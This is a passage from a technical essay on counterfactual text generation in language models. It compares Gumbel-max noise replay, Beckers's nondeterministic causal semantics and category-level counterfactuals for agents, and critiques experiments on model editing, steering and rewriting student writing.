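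John Yellott proved in 1977 that with three or more options, only Gumbel noise reproduces the softmax's probabilities. With two options, other distributions can work too, because only the difference between the two noise values matters and other distributions can produce the same difference. The proof also requires that when some options are removed, the rest keep their probabilities relative to one another. The softmax has this property, known as Luce's choice axiom, and top-k sampling relies on it too.

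The theorem is correct, but its conclusion depends entirely on accepting Thurstone's model. Inverse transform sampling falls outside that model because it uses one random number for all the tokens. The stable samplers of Lorberbom, Johnson and colleagues also fall outside it. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge this, describing their use of Thurstone's model as an appeal to precedent and Gumbel noise as a natural first step.

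Thurstone was guessing at a mental process that nobody could inspect, whereas whoever runs a language model can check how its sampler works. If it isn't a Gumbel-max sampler, the inferred noise never existed, and the counterfactual describes a different system from the one that generated the text. The argument is therefore a decent reason to adopt Gumbel noise as a convention when the sampler is unknown, but it isn't evidence of what happened in a particular run.

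### Side effects on unrelated sentences

Ravfogel and colleagues mainly use the method to check whether changes to a model are as narrow as their designers intend. If someone edits a model to place the Louvre in Rome, a sentence about a moth or a trade union should come out the same as before.

They tested three ways of changing a model. The first is knowledge editing with MEMIT, another group's method for rewriting a single fact by making a small change to the weights. They used it to make GPT2-XL place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris and, in a separate edit, koalas in New Zealand instead of Australia, but could not get the edits to work on LLaMA3-8b. The second is steering, which changes the network's internal activations while it runs and leaves the weights alone. They used it either to make answers more truthful or to make texts about men resemble texts about women. The third is instruction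 tuning, or further training on following instructions, which they studied by comparing LLaMA3-8b with Meta's instruction-tuned version.

For each comparison, the researchers took the first five words of 500 randomly selected sentences from English Wikipedia and had the original model continue them for up to 25 tokens. They then inferred the noise and generated the counterfactual. They measured how much of the original sentence the two versions share before the first difference, and how similar their meanings are, up to a maximum of 1, according to E5, a model that represents texts as lists of numbers.

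| Change to the model | Share of the sentence before the first difference | Similarity in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Louvre edit, GPT2-XL | about 50% | 0.986 |
| Koala edit, GPT2-XL | about 50% | 0.976 |
| Truthfulness steering, LLaMA3-8b | about 30% | 0.873 |
| Gender steering, LLaMA3-8b | about 30% | 0.867 |
| Gender steering, GPT2-XL | about 30% | 0.863 |
| Instruction tuning, LLaMA3-8b | about 24% | 0.870 |

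All of these changes also alter unrelated text, though knowledge editing alters it least. The size of the side effects is less clear, partly because the similarity scores have no baseline. Two unrelated continuations of the same five words might also score fairly high, in which case 0.87 would be a poor result.

The other measure counts everything after the first changed word as lost, even if the later words stay the same. In one of the instruction-tuning examples, a plant "commonly called climbing, or nodding goosefoot" becomes "leafy goosefoot", and the rest of the printed sentence is unchanged. In another, the fiddler Brittany Haas is described as a composer instead of a founding member of a trio, and the sentence ends there. The plant's sentence lost only one word, but the measure still counts the rest of it as lost.

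Small changes also add up quickly. If an edit gives each token a 5% chance of changing while the text before it is still the same, more than half of all continuations will contain a change by the 14th token. The table shows a figure of roughly 50% for knowledge editing, which is compatible with an edit that leaves 95% of individual token choices unchanged.

Only the first changed token is certain to be a direct effect of altering the model, because up to that point both versions have the same text and the same noise. Every later token also depends on the changed text before it. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that slight variations accumulate, but their measurements don't separate this accumulated divergence from the direct effect. To separate them, one could put the first changed token into the original sentence and let the unaltered model continue with the same noise, as Chatzi and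 colleagues do for changed words. Any later divergence from the original would then be caused by that token alone. A simpler check is to keep the original text fixed, run it through both models and compare their probabilities at each position.

The paper also prints five randomly chosen pairs for each altered model. For each of the two knowledge edits, four of the five continuations are identical to the originals. In the exception under the koala edit, the original continuation describes a species as native to Mexico and Central America, and the new one places it in Switzerland and Italy. This looks like a real side effect, since the edit was also about where an animal lives. In the exception under the Louvre edit, the names in a list of film actors change, which has no obvious connection to a museum. With gender steering of GPT2-XL, all five continuations changed. Five pairs are too few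 to estimate a rate, but they suggest that knowledge editing leaves many sentences untouched and completely rewrites a minority, a pattern that an average would hide.

### Sentences about the Louvre

Ravfogel and colleagues also looked at sentences that the Louvre edit should change. They had the unedited GPT2-XL continue prompts such as "The Louvre Museum in" and kept the 75 results that mentioned both Paris and the Louvre. Of the counterfactuals, 54.6% place the Louvre in Rome and 45.4% still mention Paris.

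The edit's general failure rate is probably lower than 45.4%. Three of the 13 prompts listed in the paper already contain the word "Paris", which no edit to the model can remove. The selection of sentences also matters, because all 75 originals mention Paris, so the inferred noise favors the word at the point where the model wrote it. In the three-token example, the edited model produces "Paris" in 20% of fresh runs, but in 33% of the counterfactuals of a sentence that originally contained it. The 45.4% applies only to these particular sentences, and with just 75 of them, it has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

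Some individual pairs come close to an ideal edit. One original describes a trip to Paris, then praises the beauty of the Louvre and the art history in the building. In the counterfactual, the trip is to Rome and the next sentence is identical. Another original says Bernard le Gendre established the Louvre in Paris in 1308, whereas the counterfactual says Pope Hadrian established it in Rome in 1108. It is debatable whether the new founder and date are side effects, since both follow the changed city and a pope suits Rome.

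The examples of gender steering raise the same problem more seriously. The steering method, MiMiC, uses 15,000 pairs of biographies of men and women to calculate how to shift the model's activations. In one original text generated by the instruction-tuned LLaMA3, a professor called Kyle Thompson teaches marketing, entrepreneurship and management. In the counterfactual, "he" becomes "she" and the subjects become early childhood education and child development. The pronoun changed first, so an unsteered model might have chosen similar subjects after the word "she". For a professor called Jeffrey Stanton, the workplace changes from a medical center to a school of education before any pronoun appears, so the steering itself must have caused that change.

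Steering also doesn't work reliably in these examples. One counterfactual contains the phrase "She received his B.S.", and among five randomly selected biographies by GPT2-XL, none turns a man into a woman, and one that originally used "she" now uses "he". Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues use a different method to get readable examples of what such interventions do. In *A Practical Method for Generating String Counterfactuals*, they convert the altered internal representation of a text back into text.

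### Noise for texts that people wrote

McNichols and colleagues rewrite student texts to fit a different score. Because students wrote the originals, the researchers infer the noise as if a language model had sampled the text. They call the results counterfactuals of that model, not of the student's writing process, which involves planning and revising.

Their system, the Gumbel Machine, changes the algorithm in two places. When it infers the noise, it draws the observed token's noise from a standard Gumbel distribution with a lower limit equal to the top token's score minus the observed token's score. This avoids summing over the whole vocabulary to turn scores into probabilities, but it makes the inference approximate, because the limit excludes some noise values that could have produced the text. The error can be small. In the Louvre example, this variant would keep Paris 36% of the time,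 compared with 33% for the exact method.

The other change, the factor $\beta$ that shrinks the noise during replay, matters more. With $\beta$ at 0.1, as for the summaries, a token that scores lower than the top token needs ten times the noise advantage it originally needed to be chosen. Replaying the noise with the prompt unchanged should reproduce the student's text, but at such a low setting it would lose many of the less predictable words. At that setting, $\beta$ is better understood as a control on how closely the rewrite resembles the original than as part of a counterfactual. If the rewrite runs longer than the original, the system also switches to new noise at full strength, so the end of a long rewrite is more random than the rest.

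McNichols and colleagues combined this with training. They trained the model first on student writing, then on pairs of student texts to prefer the one with the requested score. The data were 4,689 summaries by students in grades 3 to 12 and 2,279 essays by university students learning English. They measured similarity by character edit distance. To measure how well a rewrite matched the requested score, they trained GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, to grade the texts. On the summaries, its agreement with human graders was 0.62, close to the 0.64 between human graders.

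The comparison systems used only prompts. One prompt included examples of texts at each score level, and another told the model to identify the phrases responsible for the old score and replace them. The table gives some of the results, with agreement with the requested score measured on a scale where 1 is perfect and about 0 is no better than chance.

| Method | Summaries: similarity | Summaries: agreement | Essays: similarity | Essays: agreement |
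|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel Machine, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Gumbel Machine, Qwen3-4B | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| Identify and replace, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Examples in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Identify and replace, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.41 |

For summaries, the small trained models can compete with Anthropic's much larger Claude Sonnet 4.6. For essays, the Llama version only matches Claude's result with the identify-and-replace prompt. But the table doesn't show how much the noise contributes, because the comparison systems weren't trained for the task. On the summaries, the trained Llama model follows the requested score slightly better without replay, at 0.69. Replay after only the first stage of training, on student writing, gives a similarity of 0.80 and an agreement of about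 zero, so the model largely reproduces the student's text instead of changing it as instructed.

McNichols and colleagues also tested replay without the student's original text in the prompt. With $\beta$ at 1 and no extra training, rewrites of the summaries had an average similarity of 0.61 when the prompt included the original. The average fell to 0.33 when they removed the original from the prompt during both inference and replay. They got about the same figure by including the original, asking for minimal edits and using no replay. The inferred noise alone evidently does a poor job of preserving a text when the prompt changes. This may be partly because the noise is tied to positions in the text.

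Four people with experience teaching English each compared pairs of rewrites for 50 summaries, without knowing which method had produced which rewrite. One rewrite in each pair came from the Gumbel Machine and the other from the prompt asking for minimal edits, and the two sets had nearly the same average score. The teachers judged the Gumbel Machine's rewrite closer to the original in 64 cases and the other closer in 39, with 97 ties. Overall, they found neither method clearly more useful for teaching. But in the 64 cases where they judged the Gumbel Machine's rewrite closer, they preferred it as a teaching example 47 times and the other 16 times. This fits the idea that students learn more from an improved version they can recognize as their own, but no students took part in the study, and a teacher who liked a rewrite may have been generous on both questions.

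## Treating a fresh run as the counterfactual

Replaying recorded noise and inferring lost noise both assume that something hidden determined each draw, and that we can hold it fixed while we change the prompt. Beckers rejects this assumption for language models, because people set a positive temperature to make the model's choice random. If the choice is random, we can learn nothing from the output for one prompt about what the model would have drawn for another, so we find out by running the model on the other prompt.

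Beckers gives the example of a model that names "Blue" as its favorite color. We could have asked for its favorite food instead. We can't change what we asked then, but we can ask about food now and treat the answer as the counterfactual output. Both sides accept this at temperature zero, where the output is in effect a function of the prompt. Beckers extends it to every temperature. Above zero, there are many counterfactual outputs, and a new run gives one of them.

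The idea is plausible for coin tosses. Suppose a woman has two fair coins, tosses one, gets heads, and wonders what would have happened if she had tossed the other. It might have landed heads or tails, each with a probability of one half. The first toss has no bearing on this, so tossing the second coin now is as good a way as any to get an example of what might have happened.

### Causal models without hidden noise

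Beckers (2024) formalizes this idea in *Nondeterministic Causal Models*. He considers a patient who will certainly die without treatment and may or may not die with it. She goes untreated and dies. In one of Pearl's structural causal models, the noise already determines what treatment would have done, so either she would certainly have recovered or she would certainly have died, even if nobody can ever know which. The philosopher David Lewis objected to this kind of consequence in 1973. In a nondeterministic model, she might have recovered and she might not have, and no further fact determines which would have happened.

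A nondeterministic causal model consists of a set of variables, arrows from causes to effects that never form a loop, and a probability for each value of a variable given the values of its direct causes. The probability of a complete outcome is the product

$$P(V_1,\dots,V_n)=\prod_i P(V_i\mid \mathrm{PA}(V_i)),$$

where $\mathrm{PA}(V_i)$ again stands for the direct causes, or parents, of $V_i$. A structural causal model has a function and a noise term in the place of each of these probabilities.

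To answer a counterfactual question, one first updates the model with what actually happened. Suppose that variable $V$ took the value $v$ when its causes had the values $a$. For any values $a'$ of the causes, the updated probability of a value $v'$ is

$$P^{\text{new}}(v'\mid a')=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a'=a \text{ and } v'=v,\\ 0 & \text{if } a'=a \text{ and } v'\neq v,\\ P(v'\mid a') & \text{if } a'\neq a.\end{cases}$$

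We then make the change and compute the outcome from the updated probabilities. A variable keeps its actual value if all its causes keep theirs; otherwise, its probabilities from before the run apply. So we learn from the actual run only that these causes produced this effect.

The rule can give a different answer from running the system again. A crude text generator might read only the last word before it picks the next. Given the prompt "The red cat", it adds "sat down". If the prompt had been "The black cat", the last word would still have been "cat". The causes of "sat" are the same, so under the rule the generator would certainly have written "sat down" here too, whereas a fresh run might give "ran away". *Axiomatizations of causal reasoning under indeterministic causal laws* (2023) describes Beckers's counterfactuals as perhaps closer to Lewis's than to the usual ones in causal modeling.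 Lewis looked for the possible worlds that differ as little as possible from the actual one while making the supposition true.

### Why Beckers leaves the noise out

Pearl can represent any chance process in his framework, but only by adding variables that settle its outcome in advance. Beckers (2025), in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, accepts this approach when the variables stand for something real, such as a patient's medical history. In other cases they are only a modeling device, and any answer computed from them depends on how the modeler chose to define them. The statistician Philip Dawid made this complaint in 2000 and concluded that counterfactuals are meaningless where no real variable settles the outcome. Beckers still uses counterfactuals in these cases, but without the invented variables.

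Without them, a question that had no definite answer gets one. Consider again the toy model that answers 1 with probability 0.3 to prompt 1 and with probability 0.5 to prompt 0. Beckers proves that his rule gives the same results as one particular structural model, in which the answer to each prompt has its own independent draw. The four rules for the answer then have these probabilities:

- "same as the prompt": 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15
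- "opposite of the prompt": 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35
- "always 0": 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35
- "always 1": 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15

If prompt 1 led to answer 1, only "same" and "always 1" are still possible, and they are equally likely. Prompt 0 would therefore have led to answer 0 with probability 0.5, the same probability as in a fresh run with prompt 0.

For a language model, the equivalent sampler would have to draw a token in advance for every possible preceding text, then look up the ones it needs. Almost none of those tokens would ever appear in the output. Other samplers, including Gumbel-max, link the token that appeared to tokens that would have appeared in other circumstances, and Beckers sees no basis in reality for such links.

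One could reply that independence is as unobservable as a link. Beckers grants that the independence is an artifact that serves only to make the outcomes that never occurred irrelevant. The updating rule does the same without referring to those outcomes. Galhotra and Halpern, working on the problem at about the same time, arrived at an equivalent account in a different way, which also supports his.

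### The simple semantics and its proof

Beckers calls the view that a fresh run gives the counterfactual the simple semantics. For a prompt $x$ that led to output $y$, and any different prompt $x^*$,

$$P^*(y^*\mid x,y,x^*)=P(y^*\mid x^*).$$

The left side is the probability that $x^*$ would have led to $y^*$, given what actually happened. The right side is the ordinary probability that the model writes $y^*$ when it gets $x^*$. The actual output $y$ appears only on the left, so it doesn't affect the counterfactual probability.

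His main theorem is that every language model satisfies this formula if we represent it as a nondeterministic causal model. The representation has one variable for the prompt, one for each token position, and one for the finished text. The prompt fills the first positions. Each later token has a probability that depends on all the tokens before it, and the finished text simply collects them. The proof has three steps:

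1. The ordinary probability of a continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the whole text before it.
2. The counterfactual probability is the same product, calculated with the updated probabilities.
3. Updating affects the probability of a token only for the exact text that preceded it in the actual run. The changed prompt is part of the text before every later token, so none of those texts occurred in the actual run. None of the probabilities change, and the two products are equal.

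The crude generator fails at the third step because its choice of next word depends only on the last word. A large language model uses "black" as well as "cat" to choose the next word, and still uses "black" at every later step. Beckers points out that the theorem also fails for Markov decision processes, the models of step-by-step decisions for which Oberst and Sontag developed the Gumbel method. The next state in such a process depends only on the current state and action, so a changed history can lead back to a situation that actually occurred.

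Treating a fresh run as the counterfactual gives a 0.7 probability that the model would have drawn token A after the change, whether it originally drew A or B. Replay gives a probability of 1 if the model originally drew A and 0.25 if it drew B.

The difference matters when asking whether the original prompt was necessary for the answer. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, show that if there are no unobserved causes, the probability of necessity is the probability that the effect would not occur under the alternative. By this measure, the original prompt was necessary for an observed A with probability 0.3 and for an observed B with probability 0.7. With replay, the probabilities are 0 and 0.25.

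The theorem means that Pearl's three levels (observation, intervention and counterfactuals) all give the same distribution, as long as only the prompt changes. Ravfogel and colleagues insist that these are different kinds of question. Beckers agrees that they differ in meaning, since a new run produces an actual text, while a counterfactual concerns a text that might have existed but never will. He claims that the probabilities happen to be equal, and he regards this as a discovery about language models.

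### Is the sampler part of the model?

The theorem applies to a language model only if we may represent it as a nondeterministic causal model. A deterministic algorithm generates the random numbers, and whether we may ignore that algorithm depends on what we count as the model. Beckers distinguishes three ways of deciding this.

On the literal reading, everything that runs on the machine is part of the model, including the random number generator and the way it gets its seed. To get a counterfactual, one reruns exactly this machinery with another prompt, and Pearl's deterministic framework is the right tool. On the idealized reading, the model draws tokens with certain probabilities, and how the computer imitates a random draw is irrelevant. This leads to the simple semantics. Beckers places the Gumbel method between the two readings, because its users include the sampler in the causal model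 but still consider it the same language model when they replace one sampler with another.

Beckers argues against the literal reading using the example of a system that takes its seed from the clock. Suppose someone sent a prompt on Tuesday and asks what a different prompt would have produced. On the literal reading, the answer can be completely different if we add that it was Wednesday instead of Tuesday. The same can happen if the seed comes from the state of the processor or any other source. He concludes that such an answer is useful only for that exact implementation.

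This argument is weaker than it looks. The Wednesday question changes two things, so it is a different question and could easily have a different answer. A coin tossed a second later might also have landed differently, for ordinary physical reasons. The example does show that people who ask about a prompt rarely want an answer that depends on the clock. The argument also has less force against the Gumbel reading, because Chatzi and colleagues treat the noise as a variable of its own rather than the product of a clock and an algorithm. They can therefore suppose that it was Wednesday and still keep the same noise.

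Beckers draws a second argument from computer science. A probabilistic program makes random choices as it runs. He says it is standard to define the meaning of such a program by the probabilities of its results, and cites 1981 work by Dexter Kozen. Two programs with different random number generators then have the same meaning if their results have the same probabilities. By analogy, a language model remains the same model when its provider changes the sampler without changing the probabilities.

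The analogy is a good reason to ignore the generator when we ask whether two systems do the same job. It supports the simple semantics less directly, because in Pearl's framework the probabilities of the results for every input don't determine the counterfactuals. Beckers reaches a definite answer by also assuming that nothing except the preceding text influenced the draw, and the analogy alone doesn't show that this is true.

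Beckers's criticism of the Gumbel interpretation applies more to Ravfogel and colleagues, who infer noise for texts of unknown origin, than to Chatzi and colleagues, who used the same sampler for the original and the counterfactual. He also writes that neither group justifies its interpretation theoretically. This is a little unfair to Ravfogel and colleagues, who support theirs with an argument from Thurstone's model of choice.

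### A provider that stores its noise

A company could install the Gumbel-max sampler in its product and store the generator's state with every answer, a case that Beckers's paper on language models doesn't discuss. For such a system, the literal and Gumbel readings agree, provided the seed doesn't depend on the prompt, because rerunning the actual system with another prompt replays the same Gumbel noise. Storing the state also removes one of Beckers's practical objections, which is that language models keep no record of their computation, so the values needed for a literal answer are normally lost.

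Systems like this exist, at least in research. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) describes a control agent based on a language model, and a user who wonders what would have happened after a different instruction. The agent picks its tokens with Gumbel-max sampling, so its noise is known, and its choices can be replayed with the new instruction and the old noise. The agent also acts on an environment whose noise nobody recorded, so a neural network estimates that noise from the actions and the feedback that followed them. The quality of that network affects the estimated actions of the environment, but not the agent's own actions.

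This case is awkward for the simple semantics because Beckers intends his rule for causally complete models, which omit no direct cause of any variable. A stored Gumbel value is a direct cause of the token, since one can read it, change it, and get a different token. A model that leaves it out is therefore incomplete, and Beckers accepts Pearl's method wherever the noise variables are real.

Watson and Beckers show that if models may contain unobserved causes, then without further assumptions, nondeterministic and deterministic models permit exactly the same range of counterfactual answers. The simple semantics gives a single answer because it assumes there is no further cause, and a stored noise value would violate that assumption.

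Beckers's reply is about random number generators in general, which he regards as contingent implementation details that people usually ignore. He also lists AI systems among the things we can describe completely because we built them. A high-level description can be random even when everything beneath it is deterministic, and he proves that some high-level models cannot be made deterministic by adding real variables.

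That proof doesn't cover language models, though. It concerns a variable that summarizes a more detailed one, so adding the detail back would count the same fact twice. The prompt doesn't summarize the noise, since one can set either without changing the other, and the noise is easy to add to the causal model. So the reply has to rest on what people intend. We did build the causal model ourselves, but we also built the generator, and a company that stores Gumbel states to replay them plainly intends the noise to be part of the system. By Beckers's own standard of intended interpretation, replay seems to be the right method in that case. Someone who wants to know how the product tends to respond can still ignore the noise, just as one can ask about a coin's chance of landing heads after watching a particular toss.

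### An unchanged prompt and a trivial change

The formula for the simple semantics applies only when the new prompt differs from the old one. If the prompt stays the same, every token has the same causes as before, and the updating rule returns the original text with certainty. But even replacing a straight apostrophe with a curly one gives an independent draw. The table compares this independent draw with replay for tokens A and B.

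| Token drawn | Change to the prompt | Chance of A with replay | Chance of A under the simple semantics |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | 1 | 1 |
| A | the probabilities stay at 0.6 and 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 |
| A | the probabilities move to 0.7 and 0.3 | 1 | 0.7 |
| B | none | 0 | 0 |
| B | the probabilities stay at 0.6 and 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| B | the probabilities move to 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.7 |

The jump between making no change and making a change that has no effect is much larger for whole texts. If an answer has 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, and the curly apostrophe changes none of these probabilities, the chance that the model would have written the same answer still falls from 1 to $0.9^{100}$, or about 1 in 38,000.

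We can avoid the jump either by holding the noise fixed, as in replay, or by letting even the unchanged case be a new draw. A logic by Barbero, which helped prompt Beckers to develop his own, takes the second approach. In Barbero's logic, if Alice tossed a coin and got heads, it doesn't follow that the coin would have landed heads if she had tossed it. Beckers thinks this confuses a counterfactual about the toss Alice made with a prediction about what would happen if she tossed the coin again. He insists on consistency, the principle in causal inference that supposing something happened changes nothing if it actually did happen.

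This remark is consistent with Beckers's own position, though a defender of replay might turn it against him because the simple semantics also answers a question about a past run with the result of a future one. Beckers claims that the probabilities are equal for a changed prompt, but he doesn't claim this for an unchanged one.

He can also defend the jump. If a draw is truly random, it has no hidden disposition that a small change could leave intact. Tossing a coin with even slightly more force is a new toss. In his models, only things that the change can't influence are sure to stay as they were. If a bystander had bet on the toss, the coin would have landed the same way, because betting doesn't affect how coins land. But the apostrophe does influence the tokens, because it is part of the network's input.

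This defense is coherent, but it depends heavily on which arrows are in the causal graph. Beckers explicitly allows one variable to be a cause of another even if it never changes the other's probabilities. An apostrophe with no effect on any probability can therefore either count as a cause, which makes the whole answer a new draw, or not count as one, which leaves every word in place. Nothing the network computes would distinguish the two cases. This is the most serious weakness of the simple semantics for anyone who wants to know what an edit did to a particular text. It matters much less to someone comparing the probabilities for two prompts, because a trivial edit then makes only a small difference.

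### A prompt that contains the beginning of the answer

The third step of the proof has a gap. Beckers infers that because the two prompts differ, the tokens in the original prompt's positions must also differ. This doesn't follow if the new prompt is the original with more tokens added at the end.

Suppose the model gets a prompt, draws A, and then draws C when C and D were equally likely. What would it have written if the user had added A to the end of the prompt? The formula gives C and D a probability of 0.5 each. But the text before the second draw is the same in both cases, and C followed it in the actual run. If the only causes of a token are the tokens before it, then under the updating rule C is certain, and so is the rest of the original answer.

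The same thing happens for any prompt that adds the first tokens of the actual output to the original prompt. It doesn't happen if the added words differ from what the model wrote, because every later text is new. On this reading, the theorem holds for every changed prompt except those that add only the beginning of the actual output.

Beckers does not discuss the exception, but he could remove it by drawing an arrow from the prompt to every token. In his summary of the proof, he mentions the prompt as a parent of all the other variables before replacing it with the tokens that represent it. His definition seems to require these arrows, because a model has a single graph for all prompts and a long enough prompt could fill any position directly. With these arrows, a different prompt always means different causes, and the theorem holds without exception.

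The repair makes our answer depend on who supplied the A, although the network computes the same probabilities whether a user typed it or the model drew it. If a user typed it, we would have to say that the model might well have continued with D. Without the repair, we would say that it would have continued with C, which is also the answer replay gives. That answer seems more natural, so the exception may be better than the repair.

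The problem is small in practice. Chat services put special markers between a user's message and the model's answer, so the model receives different text depending on whether a word is in the message or the answer. The exceptions are models that simply continue a text and interfaces that let the user write the start of the answer.

The updating rule also covers a change in the middle of an answer, such as replacing "blue" with "purple" in Chatzi and colleagues' example. The tokens before the change have the same causes as before, so they stay as they are. Every token after it follows text that did not occur in the original run, so the model samples it again. Chatzi and colleagues compare replay with this fresh regeneration, which on Beckers's account is a correct way to produce the counterfactual.

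### Working with closed models

According to Beckers, the practical advantage of the simple semantics is that it requires only the ability to send prompts. Customers of closed models, who can't use replay, can therefore ask a counterfactual question about any past answer if they saved the prompt. Cutoffs such as top-p sampling cause no difficulty either, since they are part of what determines the probabilities.

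A single new run gives one example of what the model might have written. Estimating a probability requires many runs of the changed prompt, unless the answer is a single token and the provider reveals the token probabilities. For a yes-or-no question, 400 runs are enough to estimate the share of yes answers to within about 5 percentage points. Beckers considers the method feasible for tasks with few sensible results, such as multiple-choice questions and numerical answers, but infeasible where the probability is spread over a very large set of texts. One can still estimate the probability of a particular feature of a long text, such as a happy ending in a story about Captain Maeve, by generating several hundred stories and counting how many have it.

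Fresh runs are less efficient for measuring small effects. For tokens A and B, the usual variance formula shows that estimating the change in A's probability with the same precision takes five times as many pairs of independent runs as pairs with shared noise.

Customers also have to trust that the model hasn't changed. If the provider has updated it or altered its hidden instructions since the original answer, a new run shows how the new system responds. Customers can partly guard against this by rerunning the original prompt many times and checking whether answers like the original still appear about as often as expected.

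## Comparing alternatives by meaning instead of by token

A fresh run keeps nothing of the original answer, and replay keeps the noise behind each token. In *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues instead want to keep the meaning of what the model did. They focus mainly on agents, language models whose output a program carries out as actions. They argue that if an agent was cautious in one situation, its caution should carry over to the counterfactual one, even if different tokens express it.

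### The bear and the lion

Their example is a text adventure with numbered options. An agent sees a bear in the woods and can face it (option 1), hide (option 2) or run away (option 3). It picks option 2. The counterfactual question is what the agent would have done if it had met a lion in the jungle, where option 2 is to face the lion and the other two options are cautious. Replay makes the token "2" more likely than it would be in a fresh run, even though "2" is now the reckless choice.

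Pona and colleagues say that replay always favors the observed token in this way. For a single draw, this follows from the formula of de Mijolla and colleagues for two runs with shared noise. If the observed token had probability $p$ before the change and has probability $q$ after it, replay picks it again with a probability of at least

$$\frac{q}{1-(1-p)(1-q)},$$

which is larger than $q$ whenever both probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose the agent picks options 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 when it meets the bear, and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 when it meets the lion. A fresh run then faces the lion 30% of the time, and replay does so 60% of the time.

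Letting the agent write "hide" or "fight" instead of a number would help in this case, but using words creates other problems.

### Synonyms and shifted positions

The Gumbel-max sampler gives every token an independent noise value, even when two tokens have the same meaning. Suppose a character in a story describes her mood as "happy" with probability 0.3, "glad" with probability 0.3 and "sad" with probability 0.4. A change in the prompt makes the style more casual, and the probabilities become 0.55, 0.05 and 0.4, so the chance of a cheerful answer is still 0.6.

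If the model originally wrote "happy", replay never turns it into "sad", but if it wrote "glad", replay gives "sad" 27% of the time. This is because "glad" has lost most of its probability, and the high noise value that helped select it doesn't make "happy" any more likely to be chosen. Two runs that meant the same thing therefore have different counterfactuals, so a sampler that is counterfactually stable for words isn't necessarily stable for meanings. Replay still does better than a fresh run, which gives "sad" 40% of the time.

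The other weakness comes from tying noise to positions. Suppose the original sentence is "The ship sailed at dawn" and someone inserts "old" before "ship".

| Position | Word that the old noise favors | Word needed to continue the same sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The | The |
| 2 | ship | old (inserted) |
| 3 | sailed | ship |
| 4 | at | sailed |
| 5 | dawn | at |

At position 3, the noise favors "sailed", but the network gives that word almost no probability after "The old". The choice among "ship", "captain" and "man" is then about as random as in a fresh run, and the same happens at every later position. Suppose the rest of a text depends on ten choices between two words, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 that the inserted word doesn't change. All ten choices come out as before if the noise is in the right place. If the noise is shifted by one place, each choice has a 0.52 probability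 of matching the original, and the chance that all ten match is about 1 in 700.

Watermarking has a similar problem. Some watermarks tie a text to a secret sequence of random numbers, and inserting or deleting a word misaligns the two. The detector in *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) tries to realign them, with a fixed penalty for each insertion or deletion. But a detector works on finished text, whereas a sampler has to choose its noise before generating the next word.

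Results from the sampler of de Mijolla and colleagues, which carries noise from step to step, suggest how much the shift matters. When they rephrased questions, the base Mistral 7B model's answers had an average similarity of 72.0 out of 100 with independent noise, 78.6 with shared noise tied to positions, and 80.9 with noise carried from step to step. For the base Llama 3 model, the figures were 71.2, 76.7 and 80.1. In the two instruction-tuned models, carrying the noise along added less than a point.

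These results also count against a stronger claim by Pona and colleagues, that token-level replay carries little or no meaning into the new context when an agent writes free text. Noise tied to positions evidently carries some meaning, at least between paraphrases. Noise carried from step to step can even transfer habits of style between unrelated questions. In a test with 20 programming questions, the chance that two answers agreed on whether to begin directly with code was 0.73 when they shared this noise and 0.50 when they did not.

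### From an action to its meaning and back

The alternative that Pona and colleagues propose is to compute the counterfactual for a category of actions and then find an action that fits it. They call the category an abstraction. With the bear and the lion, the procedure goes as follows:

1. Choose the categories, here "cautious" and "courageous", and a rule that assigns one to each action in its context. Hiding from the bear is cautious.
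2. Add up the probabilities of the actions in each category. Caution has a probability of 0.8 with the bear and 0.7 with the lion.
3. Infer the noise behind the observed category and reuse it in the new context. Since caution has become less likely, it persists with probability 0.7/0.8 = 0.875.
4. Go back from categories to actions. The two cautious options share the 0.875 in proportion to their ordinary probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2.

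| Option | Meaning with the lion | Fresh run | Replay of the token's noise | Counterfactual by category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cautious | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.625 |
| 2 | face the lion | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.125 |
| 3 | cautious | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

For free text, nobody can list all the possible actions. One samples many texts in both contexts, classifies them, and gives each text $a'$ from the new context $s'$ the probability

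$$P^*(a') = P(a'\mid s')\sum_{y'}\frac{P^*(y')}{P(y'\mid s')}\,P(y'\mid a',s').$$

Here $P^*(y')$ is the counterfactual probability of category $y'$ from step 3. The sum raises the probability of a text if its category has become more likely than in a fresh run, and lowers it otherwise. The method needs only samples, so it works with closed models, as Beckers's does.

Step 3 differs from the paper's formulas, which infer only the noise in the classifier's decision and sample the action again. In this example, the context and the action determine the category, so the classifier has no noise. The formulas would therefore give the same probabilities as a fresh run, and none of the agent's caution would carry over. But Pona and colleagues also describe the step as inference over the action and its classification combined. Their results fit that description better, so the table attaches the noise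 to the category as a whole.

In either case, we have to assume where the noise enters. With three or more categories, the answer also depends on which stable sampler we choose, as it does for tokens. A company can record the noise used to sample its tokens, but there is no category noise to record because no real sampler draws categories.

Pona and colleagues prove that averaging their counterfactuals over the noise gives the model's ordinary probabilities in the new context. This property, called marginal preservation, also holds in the example. An agent that was courageous with the bear would certainly face the lion, so the average chance of facing the lion is $0.8 \times 0.125 + 0.2 \times 1 = 0.3$, the same as in a fresh run.

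However, unlike replay, the method does not guarantee the original text when nothing changes, because step 3 returns the original category but step 4 draws a new text from it. Pona and colleagues accept that they are inferring what happens to a category of outcomes and not to an individual one. This matters more when the categories are larger, and if a single category contains every text, the method is equivalent to a fresh run.

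### Experiments on games, biographies and comments

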